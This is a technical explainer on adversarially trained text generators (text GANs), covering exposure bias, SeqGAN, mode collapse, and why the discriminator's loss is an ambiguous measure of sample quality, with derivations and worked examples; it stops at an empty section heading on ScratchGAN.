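# Evaluating adversarially trained text generators, and whether discriminator loss tracks sample quality

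## Text generators trained against a discriminator, and what evaluating them means

A text generator is a model that produces sentences, usually trained to predict each next word of real text. Adversarial training adds a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell real text from the generator's output. The generator learns to produce text that the discriminator classifies as real. Together, the two networks form a generative adversarial network (GAN), called a text GAN when the generator produces text. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the method and demonstrated it on images. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2016) extended it to words.

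Every such training run already computes the discriminator's loss, which is low when the discriminator separates real from generated text easily and high when it cannot. A rising loss often does not mean that the text is getting better, and researchers have proposed many other measures to replace it.

### Predicting the next word

Most text generators are autoregressive: they write from left to right, one token at a time (a word, part of a word or a character), and the probability of each token depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ is then a product, which de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, write as

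$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. To generate, a program draws the first word from the model's distribution over the vocabulary, feeds that word back in as input, draws the second, and continues to the end.

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts $\theta$ to maximize the probability of real text. At each position, the model receives the true preceding words and outputs a distribution over the next word. The loss is the negative log of the probability it gave to the true next word. A model trained this way, called a maximum-likelihood model, is the baseline for text GANs.

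The same calculation on text kept out of training gives the standard measure of a language model. Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, define it from the average cross-entropy over $n$ test tokens:

$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = 2^{H}.$$

A perplexity of 42 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as a uniform choice among 42 words. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues measured this perplexity for a maximum-likelihood model of news sentences with a vocabulary of about 5,700 words, compared with 5,725 for random guessing. For models that generate text character by character, researchers report $H$ itself, in bits per character. Lower values are better for both measures.

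### Exposure bias

Adversarial training appealed to people working on text because the ordinary method always has the model continue from real words during training, whereas in use it continues from its own. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described how one early mistake might put the model in a situation that never came up in training and so lead to more mistakes. A few months later, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

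Their own remedy was to randomly feed the model either the true previous word or one it had generated at each position in training, with the share of generated words growing over time. This improved image captions. But the target at each position stayed the same whatever the model was fed, and Ranzato and colleagues gave an example of the problem this causes. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the next training target is "walk" again.

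A GAN avoids exposure bias because its generator writes whole sentences during training, as it does in use, and the discriminator scores them. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) traces a series of text GANs to the hope of solving the problem this way. In its experiments, however, exposure bias appeared to do less harm than the difficulties of adversarial training.

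### The adversarial game

In the original design the generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample $G(z)$, and the discriminator $D$ outputs the probability that its input is real. Goodfellow and colleagues set the two against each other over a single quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real examples a high probability of being real, and the second is high when it gives generated examples a low probability of being real. Training updates the discriminator's parameters to raise $V$ and the generator's parameters to lower it.

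The discriminator loss is $-V/2$, the average cross-entropy per example on an equal mix of real and generated text. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A discriminator that answers one half to everything has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$; one that is always right and certain has a loss of 0. A discriminator that is confidently wrong can go above 0.693. (For an ideal discriminator the loss also corresponds to a distance between the real and the generated distribution.)

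A round of training in Goodfellow and colleagues' algorithm runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of real examples and have the generator produce a batch of equal size.
2. Run the discriminator on both batches, compare its outputs with the true labels, and update its parameters to reduce its loss. This step can repeat several times per round; Goodfellow and colleagues did it once.
3. Generate a new batch, run the discriminator on it, and update only the generator, so that its samples get a higher probability of being real.

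Step 3 needs a correction in practice. Early in training, the samples are so poor that $D(G(z))$ is close to zero, where $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ is almost flat, so the generator gets hardly any gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which is steep there.

The discriminator learns from correctly labelled real and generated examples, while the generator learns only from the discriminator's response to its own samples. Goodfellow points out in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that the training data do not appear in the generator's objective. If the discriminator has not learned some property of real text, adversarial training does not push the generator towards it.

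### Why text is harder than images

In an image GAN, the gradient runs from the discriminator's output back through the image into the generator. It indicates how to change each pixel, and a small change, such as raising brightness from 0.50 to 0.51, still produces a valid pixel. Yu and colleagues observe that a slight change to a word usually corresponds to no word in the vocabulary, so the generator cannot use the discriminator's gradient. The tutorial lists three ways around this problem: replacing the discrete choice with a smooth approximation, generating continuous values and decoding them into words, or using the discriminator's output as a reward for reinforcement learning.

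SeqGAN took the last route, with an algorithm from 1992, REINFORCE. It rests on an identity that de Masson d'Autume and colleagues give as

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[R(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[R(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)].$$

The left-hand side is the direction in which to change the parameters to increase the expected reward $R$. A program can estimate the right-hand side by sampling. It generates a sentence, has the discriminator score it, and raises the log-probability of the sentence's words in proportion to the score. The reward is treated as a plain number, so no gradient has to pass through the discriminator or the choice of words. These are called policy gradient methods.

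The estimate is noisy. It is right on average, but any single sample can be far off. The generator also has a very large space of sentences to search, which Ranzato and colleagues put at the vocabulary size raised to the power of the sentence length. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, that is between $10^{40}$ and $10^{120}$ possibilities, and a generator that starts from random parameters will almost never produce a good one.

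### SeqGAN

SeqGAN's generator is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a summary of the preceding words from step to step. Its discriminator is a convolutional network, which scans the sentence through windows of various widths and outputs the probability that the complete sentence is real.

That discriminator can only score finished sentences, while the generator needs to know which of its words helped. Yu and colleagues solved this with rollouts. To value the fourth word of a twenty-word sentence, the program keeps the first four words, has the generator complete the sentence $N$ times, and averages the discriminator's scores:

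$$Q(x_1 \dots x_{t-1},\, x_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D(x^{(n)}), \qquad t < T,$$

where each $x^{(n)}$ is one completion. For the last word, the score of the finished sentence serves directly.

Yu and colleagues first trained the generator by maximum likelihood until it stopped improving, then trained the discriminator on real sentences and the generator's samples, and only then began adversarial training, alternating between the two. When they cut the first phase to 20 passes through the data, the adversarial phase improved the generator slowly and unstably. Their explanation is that a nearly random generator gets a low score for almost everything it writes, so the reward varies too little to distinguish good words from bad. Most later text GANs used the same procedure. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues note that these also kept the adversarial phase short, often with a small learning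 rate, which makes it hard to say how much the discriminator contributed to the final text.

SeqGAN outperformed maximum-likelihood training in both of these reported tests. In an artificial test, Yu and colleagues used a randomly initialised LSTM as the source of real text and measured how improbable each generator's samples were under it. The maximum-likelihood model scored 9.04 and SeqGAN 8.74, where lower is better. They then asked 70 experts on Chinese poetry to judge whether each of 60 poems came from a person or a machine. The experts attributed real poems to a person 60% of the time, SeqGAN's 54% and the maximum-likelihood model's 42%.

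But both tests score texts one at a time. Caccia and colleagues object that a model that kept repeating one highly probable sequence would win the artificial test.

### Quality, diversity and mode collapse

The objection turns on the difference between quality, which is how good each text is taken singly, and diversity, which is how much of the variety of real text the samples cover taken as a set. Suppose the real text is local news, and three generators each produce three sentences:

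| Generator | Samples | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "The council approved the new bridge on Monday." "The council approved the new school on Monday." "The council approved the new budget on Monday." | High | Low |
| B | "Rain approved the missing half of spring." "Police will gallery two harbour." "The match near museum delayed a boats." | Low | High |
| C | "The library will close early on Friday." "Two runners shared first place in the marathon." "Divers found the missing boat near the harbour." | High | High |

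A reader who saw one sentence from A and one from C would have no reason to prefer either. Generator A shows mode collapse, meaning it produces only a few kinds of output. According to the tutorial, complete collapse is rare, but partial collapse, as in the table, is common.

The adversarial game allows this because the generator's best response to a fixed discriminator is to put all its probability on whichever text gets the highest score. The discriminator then learns to reject that text, and the generator moves to another. The tutorial reproduces a toy experiment in which a generator cycled through the modes of the data, covering only one at a time. In text, Caccia and colleagues saw the entropy of their generator's output, a measure of its spread, drop sharply as soon as they switched from maximum likelihood to adversarial training. Human judges who read single samples would not notice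 this loss of variety.

### Why evaluation became a problem of its own

A maximum-likelihood model's loss is measured on held-out text that stays the same, so a lower loss means the model predicts that text better. The discriminator's loss depends on both the generator and the discriminator, which keep changing during training, and a step that helps one can undo the other's progress.

In a toy game from the tutorial, one player controls a number $x$ and tries to make the product $xy$ small, while the other controls $y$ and tries to make it large. The equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$. If both players follow their gradients in very small steps, $x$ and $y$ circle that point forever. The product $xy$ rises and falls at regular intervals while the players get no closer to the equilibrium. Someone watching only $xy$ would see apparent progress for one player, then the other. Text GANs do not necessarily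 behave this way, but no theorem rules it out for networks of realistic size.

Perplexity can't be computed directly for many GANs, because they turn noise into samples without defining an explicit probability for each one. Goodfellow and colleagues listed this among the disadvantages of their method, used a rough estimate from samples instead, and called for research on how to evaluate such models.

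SeqGAN is an exception because its generator is autoregressive, so Tevet and colleagues could compute its likelihood directly on Wikipedia text. It scored 1.85 bits per character after pretraining and 1.99 after adversarial training, so by this measure adversarial training made the model worse. They also found the few samples they read slightly worse after adversarial training. Likelihood alone cannot establish that sample quality fell, since Theis, van den Oord and Bethge showed in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) that a model's likelihood and the visual quality of its samples are largely independent for high-dimensional data such as images. In a broader comparison, *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly, 2018) found an ordinary language model at least as good as every GAN tested.

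Researchers have since revived the method at a much larger scale. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters against discriminators built from the same kind of model, using answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat in place of real text. As before, training starts with a warm-up phase and then uses the discriminator's score as the reward for a policy gradient. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes a system that uses human-written answers as the real examples and applies the discriminator's score only to outputs that pass an automatic check. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an adversarial game for alignment and for producing synthetic data. As in earlier work, a discriminator trained on the generator's latest output has a target that moves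 after every update, a difficulty that Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*.

A change in a discriminator's loss does not by itself show whether the generated text has become better, worse or neither. If the loss rises from 0.40 to 0.60 during a run, the generator may have improved. It may also have switched from one narrow set of sentences to another that the discriminator has not yet learned to recognise, or the discriminator may have had too few updates to keep up. A fall in the loss is just as ambiguous, because a discriminator can get better at its task while the text stays the same.

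## What the discriminator's loss measures in theory

Much of the ambiguity in the loss comes from training two networks at once. The theory avoids this by holding the generator fixed and assuming the discriminator is the best possible function of a text. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that in this ideal case, the loss depends only on the distance between real and generated text.

### The best possible discriminator

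Write $p(x)$ for the probability of a text $x$ in real writing and $q(x)$ for the probability that the generator produces it. In this notation the loss of a discriminator $D$ is

$$L(D) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_x \big[\,p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1-D(x))\,\big].$$

An unrestricted discriminator can choose its output for each text separately, so each term of the sum has its own minimum. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives $p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1-D(x))$, and therefore

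$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

This is the probability that a copy of $x$ drawn from an equal mix of real and generated text is real. A text equally common in both sources gets 1/2, a text the generator never produces gets 1, and a text that never occurs in real writing gets 0.

To find the loss of this discriminator, let $m = (p+q)/2$ be the average of the two distributions. Then $D^* = p/2m$ and $1-D^* = q/2m$. Substituting these and taking the factor of 2 out of each logarithm leaves

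$$L(D^*) = \log 2 - \left[\frac{1}{2}\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{m(x)}\right] = \log 2 - \mathrm{JSD}(p,q).$$

The bracket is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Each of its two sums is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio of two distributions, taken over the one in the numerator. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 only if real and generated text have the same distribution, and its maximum is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, when they have no text in common. Goodfellow and colleagues state the result as $V = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}$, which is the same equation before halving and changing the sign. Their proof is for data with a density, such as idealised images, but *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) generalises it to data that need not be continuous, such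 as text.

With an ideal discriminator, the loss tracks progress in the sense that a higher loss means the generator's distribution is closer to that of real text.

A loss close to 0.693, the chance level, means that single texts are hard to classify, but two large collections may still be easy to tell apart. *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) relates the divergence to the number of samples from a single source that a classifier needs to identify that source. A classifier that knows both distributions can add up the log-ratios $\log(p/q)$ over all the samples. Its error rate is then at most $\epsilon$ once it has $\log(1/\epsilon)/\mathrm{JSD}$ samples, with the divergence in nats. For an optimal loss of 0.683, just 0.01 below chance, 461 texts are therefore enough to identify the source with 99% reliability. If the classifier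 instead makes a separate yes-or-no decision on each text and takes a majority vote, the guarantee requires about 44,000 texts, because the vote ignores how strong the evidence from each text was.

### Two different faults with the same loss

Suppose real text consists of four sentences, all equally likely. Generator A writes only two of them, each half the time. Generator B writes nonsense half the time, and otherwise writes one of the four sentences, each equally often.

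For each sentence that A writes, $p = 1/4$ and $q = 1/2$, so the ideal discriminator outputs $1/3$. For the two sentences A never writes, it outputs 1. For B, each of the four sentences has $q = 1/8$, so the discriminator outputs $2/3$ for these and 0 for nonsense. The remaining values follow from the formulas above.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Misses half of the real sentences | Half of the output is nonsense |
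| Ideal output for a correct generated sentence | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Average loss on real text | 0.549 | 0.405 |
| Average loss on generated text | 0.405 | 0.549 |
| Discriminator loss | 0.477 | 0.477 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| KL divergence from real to generated, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ | Infinite | 0.693 |
| KL divergence from generated to real, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ | 0.693 | Infinite |

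Generator A has lost diversity and generator B has lost quality, yet the loss, the divergence and the accuracy are the same for both. This is because swapping the labels "real" and "generated" turns A's situation into B's, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same whichever distribution comes first. Logging the loss on real and generated text separately would distinguish the two generators, but averaging the two losses removes most of that information.

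The KL divergences in the last two rows depend on direction. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that maximum-likelihood training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which penalises a generator extremely heavily for missing part of the data and very lightly for producing samples that look fake. By that measure, A is infinitely bad and B is tolerable. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, reverses this ranking. The Jensen-Shannon divergence lies between the two and does not distinguish between these kinds of error, so an ideal discriminator's loss does not either.

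Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, observed the same mixture of faults in practice. They trained GANs on toy data made of several clusters, and at intervals they froze the generator and optimised a separate discriminator against it. The resulting loss correlated with both the number of clusters the generator covered and the number of samples that landed close to a cluster. They recommend it for detecting mode collapse and judging sample quality, but a single value cannot show whether poor coverage or poor sample quality is responsible.

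The score that an ideal discriminator gives to one text is no purer a measure of quality. A correct sentence gets $1/3$ if generator A wrote it and $2/3$ if generator B did, although it is the same sentence. The score reflects how often the generator writes a text compared with how often people do. Ma and colleagues prove the equivalent for the discriminators in their language-model training, which compare a teacher model's answer with a student's answer to the same prompt. The optimal score is

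$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\tau(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $x$ is now the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\tau$ the teacher's distribution and $q$ the distribution of the student answers used to train the discriminator. The constant $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. In their example the teacher gives one type of answer 80% of the time and another type 20% of the time, while the student does the opposite. The first type then scores higher by 2.77. If half of the student answers in the discriminator's training data come from earlier versions of the student, which gave both types equally often, the gap shrinks to 2.01. Neither the answers nor the current student has changed.

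A different way of turning the discriminator's output into a reward changes the distance that training minimises, but that distance can still be symmetric. In *Right in the Right Way* the reward is the discriminator's estimated probability that the text is human-written. With an ideal discriminator, this corresponds to minimising another symmetric measure, the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. Generators A and B would both receive an average reward of exactly $1/3$.

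### Saturation

Suppose a generator writes excellent news reports with one typing error in each, and real reports have none. No generated text matches a real one, so the ideal discriminator outputs 1 for every real text and 0 for every generated text. Its loss is 0 and the divergence is 0.693. A generator that produces random words gets the same two values. The loss has saturated, meaning that it has reached the end of its range and no longer reflects how much the generated text differs from real text. If a generator improved from many errors per report to one, the optimal loss would stay at 0 throughout.

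Arjovsky and Bottou showed that this can be the normal situation for images. An image generator turns a short list of random numbers into a much longer list of pixel values, so its outputs lie on a thin surface in the space of all possible images. Real images probably lie on such a surface too. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over a sizeable area, just as two curves drawn at random on paper cross at points but don't run along each other. Under these conditions, some discriminator is always right, and the divergence is $\log 2$ however close the surfaces are.

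"Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks" tests the prediction that a discriminator can perfectly separate real samples from generated ones. It trains DCGAN, a convolutional image GAN, for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the training data, then freezes the generator at each point and trains a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator's error fell rapidly towards zero, even after 25 passes, when the samples were remarkably good. Its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 steps. A perfect discriminator also leaves the generator with almost nothing to learn from, because small changes to a sample don't change the discriminator's output.

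The geometric argument does not carry over directly to text, because sentences are separate points with no surfaces between them. An autoregressive model with the usual softmax output gives every possible sequence a nonzero probability, so real and generated text overlap and the optimal loss is never exactly 0. It can come very close, however, and it depends heavily on the length of the text. The table gives the optimal loss at three lengths for a generator that reproduces the distribution of real text exactly, except that each word has a 1% chance of a typing error, again assuming that real text has none.

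| Length of text | Generated texts without an error | Optimal discriminator loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 82% | 0.625 |
| 100 words | 37% | 0.397 |
| 500 words | 0.7% | 0.020 |

Per-word quality is the same in all three rows, but the loss is near chance for short sentences and within 0.02 of the value for random words for a 500-word article. Losses on texts of different lengths are therefore not comparable, and for long texts even an ideal discriminator's loss is a poor measure of quality.

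Some text GANs do meet the original conditions. In the character-level model of *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), the generator outputs a vector of continuous values for each character and never makes a discrete choice. Real text in this format consists only of zeros and ones, so a discriminator might quickly learn to reject anything else, regardless of what it spells. The paper used a Wasserstein critic, which is trained on a different measure of distance, and the ordinary GAN objective gave no comparable results with this generator. *Adversarial Feature Matching for Text Generation* (2017) argues more generally that if real and generated sentences never coincide, the divergence is constant and provides no learning signal.

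Hiding irrelevant detail from the discriminator can reduce saturation. The story-writing system in *Right in the Right Way* gives its discriminator a compressed description of each story, written by another language model, instead of the story. The description is unlikely to reproduce a typing error. Merging different texts into one description lowers the Jensen-Shannon divergence or leaves it unchanged, so the optimal loss rises or stays the same. But a loss at chance then shows only that the descriptions have the same distribution, and the stories may still differ in anything the descriptions leave out.

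Saturation also arises because $p(x)$ is unknown for real text and we have only a finite sample from it. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) show in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that the Jensen-Shannon divergence between a continuous distribution and any finite sample from it is $\log 2$, the maximum. Long texts behave in nearly the same way. Two collections of 10,000 news articles from the same newspapers will share almost no articles, so a discriminator with enough memory could memorize which collection each article belongs to and reach a loss of 0, even though both collections came from the same source. This memorization would not help it classify new articles. A low loss on its training examples is therefore no evidence of a difference between the sources, and only the loss on held-out text is informative.

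### The bound for an actual discriminator

No real discriminator is ideal, but its expected loss still has a definite relation to the divergence. Dorent, Golland and Wells (2025), in *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences*, derive it for any classifier trained on an equal mix of two sources:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \log 2 - L(D) + \delta(D), \qquad \delta(D) \ge 0.$$

The term $\delta(D)$ is the average KL divergence between the ideal probabilities and those that the discriminator outputs. It is 0 only if the discriminator is ideal. Since it cannot be negative,

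$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) \ge \log 2 - L(D).$$

The inequality gives only a lower bound on the divergence. If a discriminator has an expected loss of 0.40 on held-out text, the divergence is at least 0.293, no matter how the discriminator was built or how badly it was trained. Estimating the loss from a finite test set introduces sampling error, but enough examples make it small. If the loss is 0.69, the divergence is at least 0.003, which rules out almost nothing. The generator may be nearly perfect, or it may be producing random words while the discriminator outputs one half for every input.

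Overconfidence can also raise the loss. An ideal discriminator of generator A's sentences is right 75% of the time and has a loss of 0.477. A discriminator that makes the same decisions but always assigns 95% probability to its choice has a loss of 0.787, which is worse than chance. The bound is then negative and therefore useless, even though the 75% accuracy alone would have shown that the generated and real text differ.

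The size of $\delta$ depends on how thoroughly the discriminator has been trained. *Adding A Filter Based on The Discriminator to Improve Unconditional Text Generation* (2020) approximates the ideal discriminator for a finished generator by training a convolutional network until it converges, which takes many passes through the data. The network has the same architecture and settings as SeqGAN's discriminator. In adversarial training, the discriminator gets only tens of batches per round. The loss recorded during training is therefore the optimal loss plus a gap whose size is unknown and can change from round to round.

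A reliably low loss proves only that generated text differs from real text, not that it is worse. If a preprocessing script leaves a space at the end of every real sentence but not at the end of generated ones, a discriminator can reach a loss close to 0 even when the generated text is flawless. To find out whether the difference matters, someone has to look at what the discriminator has detected.

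### Discriminators of limited size

A high discriminator loss is not reliable evidence of good samples, because the discriminator might be badly trained. Arora and colleagues showed that a high loss can mislead even when the discriminator is the best possible for its size.

Consider a generator that has memorised a fixed list of real texts and picks from it at random. Every sample is perfect, but the generator can write nothing else. An unlimited discriminator could learn the list. A network with $k$ parameters can only implement a limited variety of functions, and if the list is a long enough random sample of real text, every one of those functions has nearly the same average on the list as on real text in general. None of them can then separate the two. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, a list of

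$$\frac{k}{\epsilon^2}$$

texts is long enough to keep the measured distance below $\epsilon$. Here the distance is twice the gap between $\log 2$ and the lowest loss that any network of this size can reach. (The theorem needs a bounded loss, so it applies to the logarithm only after a small change that stops it from running to minus infinity.) Giving the discriminator more real text to learn from makes no difference, since its own size is what limits it.

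For a discriminator with a million parameters and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives a list of about 100 million texts. No reader would notice the repetition. The list is still a tiny part of the $10^{40}$ or more possible sentences mentioned earlier, though only a fraction of those are sentences that anyone would write. The theorem shows that a loss near 0.693 cannot guarantee diversity. It does not show that training leads to a generator limited to such a list, or that discriminators in practice overlook much shorter lists.

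Counting duplicate samples can reveal a lack of variety that the discriminator misses. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017), Arora and Zhang propose a test based on the birthday paradox, the fact that in a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. If a batch of $s$ samples often contains a duplicate, the generator probably has only about $s^2$ different outputs. The generator with 100 million texts would be more likely than not to repeat itself within about 12,000 samples. The test can underestimate the number of different outputs, because a generator that writes one text 10% of the time but is otherwise highly varied will also produce duplicates quickly. Arora and Zhang note that such repetition would itself be a failure of training.

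Limiting the discriminator's size also has an advantage. Arora and colleagues prove that the distance a limited discriminator measures is nearly the same on a moderately large sample as on the full distributions, which is not true of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A weak discriminator can miss a loss of diversity, but a very powerful one can find differences between samples that do not exist between their sources.

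Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, replied that the dilemma comes from asking too much of the discriminator. It only has to detect the imitations of real text that its particular generator can produce, and a random list of 100 million memorised texts may not be among them. They call this property restricted approximability: for every distribution that the generator can represent, the distance measured by the discriminator is small only if the Wasserstein distance is small. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A generator that leaves out many well-separated parts of the data has a large Wasserstein distance, so a suitable discriminator would detect the omission.

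Discriminators that can detect any missing part of the data exist for several families of generators. A one-layer network is enough for Gaussian distributions, and a network slightly deeper than the generator is enough for invertible neural networks. The construction for invertible networks uses the log-ratio $\log p - \log q$, which also determines an ideal discriminator's output. If the discriminator can represent this ratio for any pair of distributions in the generator's family, it can detect any part of the data that the generator misses.

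Bai and colleagues also trained small GANs to reproduce a circle and a spiral in two dimensions. At intervals they trained a separate discriminator from scratch, and the distance it measured closely followed the Wasserstein distance. They conjecture that mode collapse in practice happens because of poor optimisation rather than because discriminators can't detect it. They add that the loss reported during training is usually not the quantity in their theorems, because training balances the two networks and does not fully optimise the discriminator.

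Their guarantees assume that the generator's family contains the real distribution, and the neural-network results are for continuous data. Part of the idea still suits text, because an autoregressive generator computes $\log q(x)$ explicitly. A discriminator containing two such models could represent the log-ratio if one of them matched real text exactly. The discriminators of Chi and colleagues are language models, so they are at least of the right type, but it is unclear whether any language model matches real text that well.

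*Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) later showed that some restriction on the generator is unavoidable. It uses pseudorandom generators from cryptography, which stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. A pseudorandom generator that turns $n$ random bits into $2n$ can produce at most $2^n$ of the $2^{2n}$ possible strings, a negligible share. If pseudorandom generators of a certain simple kind exist, as cryptographers widely believe, then a small neural network can act as one. Its output is far from the target distribution, but no discriminator of reasonable size can detect this, even one much larger than the generator. The result holds for continuous data and for strings of discrete symbols. Chen and colleagues also built such a generator, and a discriminator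 trained by standard methods failed to distinguish its output from random data.

The two results are compatible. Bai and colleagues had already noted that arbitrary networks could probably imitate randomness in this way, and their assumptions exclude such networks. There is also no sign that ordinary training produces a pseudorandom generator by accident. Chen and colleagues rule out only a general theorem that a generator must have learned the distribution of real text if no discriminator of practical size can do better than guessing.

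*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a related result for language models trained without a discriminator. It considers discriminators that are recurrent networks of bounded size. Each receives the beginning of a real document followed by a continuation of $k$ tokens, which is either the true one or the model's. The paper proves that approximately minimising the ordinary next-token loss is enough to produce a model whose continuations no such network can distinguish from real ones. Maximum-likelihood training alone can therefore raise such a discriminator's loss to chance level.

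## What the discriminator's loss shows during training

During training the discriminator is never ideal, so its expected loss exceeds the optimal loss by the gap $\delta$. Training it to its optimum before every generator update would shrink the gap, but *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) notes that this may take too much computation. In practice a program updates both networks at once, or makes a fixed number of discriminator updates for each generator update. Either way, the discriminator is still learning when the program logs its loss, and much of what it has learned concerns earlier versions of the generator.

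### One generator, several losses

Generator A from the previous section produces only two of four equally common sentences, and the optimal discriminator's loss against it is 0.477. In the table, this generator stays fixed and only the discriminator changes.

| Discriminator | Output for the two sentences A writes | Output for the two sentences A never writes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.33 | 1 | 0.477 |
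| Regularised, so that outputs stay between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.612 |
| Untrained, or too small to tell the sentences apart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Overconfident | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.787 |
| Ideal for an earlier generator | 0.83 | 0.36 | 1.20 |

The text is equally good and equally varied in every row, but the loss ranges from 0.477 to 1.20.

The last row assumes that the generator used to write all four sentences, but that the two A omits made up 90% of its output. Against that earlier version, an ideal discriminator has a loss of 0.591. When the generator switches entirely to the other two sentences, the loss jumps to 1.20 before the discriminator adjusts, then falls to 0.477 once it has caught up. Someone watching the log would think the generator had improved greatly and then got worse, when it had only lost diversity.

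Regularisation techniques, which keep a network from fitting its training examples too closely, can produce what the second row describes. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay pulls its parameters towards zero. Both tend to make a discriminator's outputs less extreme. Changing the dropout rate can therefore change the loss even if the generator stays the same, and losses from runs with different settings are on different scales.

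Small training sets distort the loss in the other direction, because the discriminator can easily memorise them. Its training loss then falls towards 0, and it gives good new sentences low scores because it has not memorised them. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues found that their discriminator quickly overfitted the Penn Treebank, a small corpus of news text. They thought stronger regularisation could probably have solved this, but moved to larger datasets instead.

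### A generator can improve while the ideal loss stays at zero

In *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) tested whether a generator improves by gradually reducing the Jensen-Shannon divergence, as the theory in the previous section might suggest. They used a problem where the divergence gives no guidance. The real data were points on a straight line in a high-dimensional space, and the generator could also produce only points on a line. In one demonstration, the two lines started out parallel. As long as the lines do not touch, the ideal discriminator's loss is 0, however close they are.

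The generator found the right line anyway. It used the objective that Goodfellow and colleagues recommend in practice, $\log D$, which stays steep where $\log(1-D)$ is almost flat. The generator can therefore still get a useful gradient from a discriminator that is almost certain, provided that the discriminator's log-odds vary from point to point. Fedus and colleagues conclude that the divergence describes where training should end, but that training need not reduce it at every step. In their higher-dimensional experiments, this plain GAN fitted the data less closely than versions with extra regularisation.

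For most of such a run, an ideal discriminator's loss would stay at 0 while the generator approached the data, so a flat, low loss does not prove that the generator has stopped improving. However, the experiment used continuous points, and most text GANs train their generators by policy gradient, which does not pass gradients through the discriminator. A similar conclusion holds for these text GANs, but for a different reason, explained below in the discussion of ScratchGAN.

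Fedus and colleagues also varied the number of discriminator updates per generator update. Their GAN did worse with 100 than with 1, 5 or 10. More updates should bring the discriminator closer to its optimum, which would make its loss a better estimate of the divergence, but here they made the generator worse. A gradient penalty reduced the harm. It adds the term

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\big[(\lVert\nabla_{\hat{x}} D(\hat{x})\rVert_2 - 1)^2\big]$$

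to the discriminator's loss, which discourages the output from changing too steeply around the points $\hat{x}$, chosen near the real data or between real and generated samples. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a program logs the total, the recorded value is no longer a cross-entropy, and the bound on the divergence from the previous section does not apply to it until someone subtracts the penalty.

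### ScratchGAN

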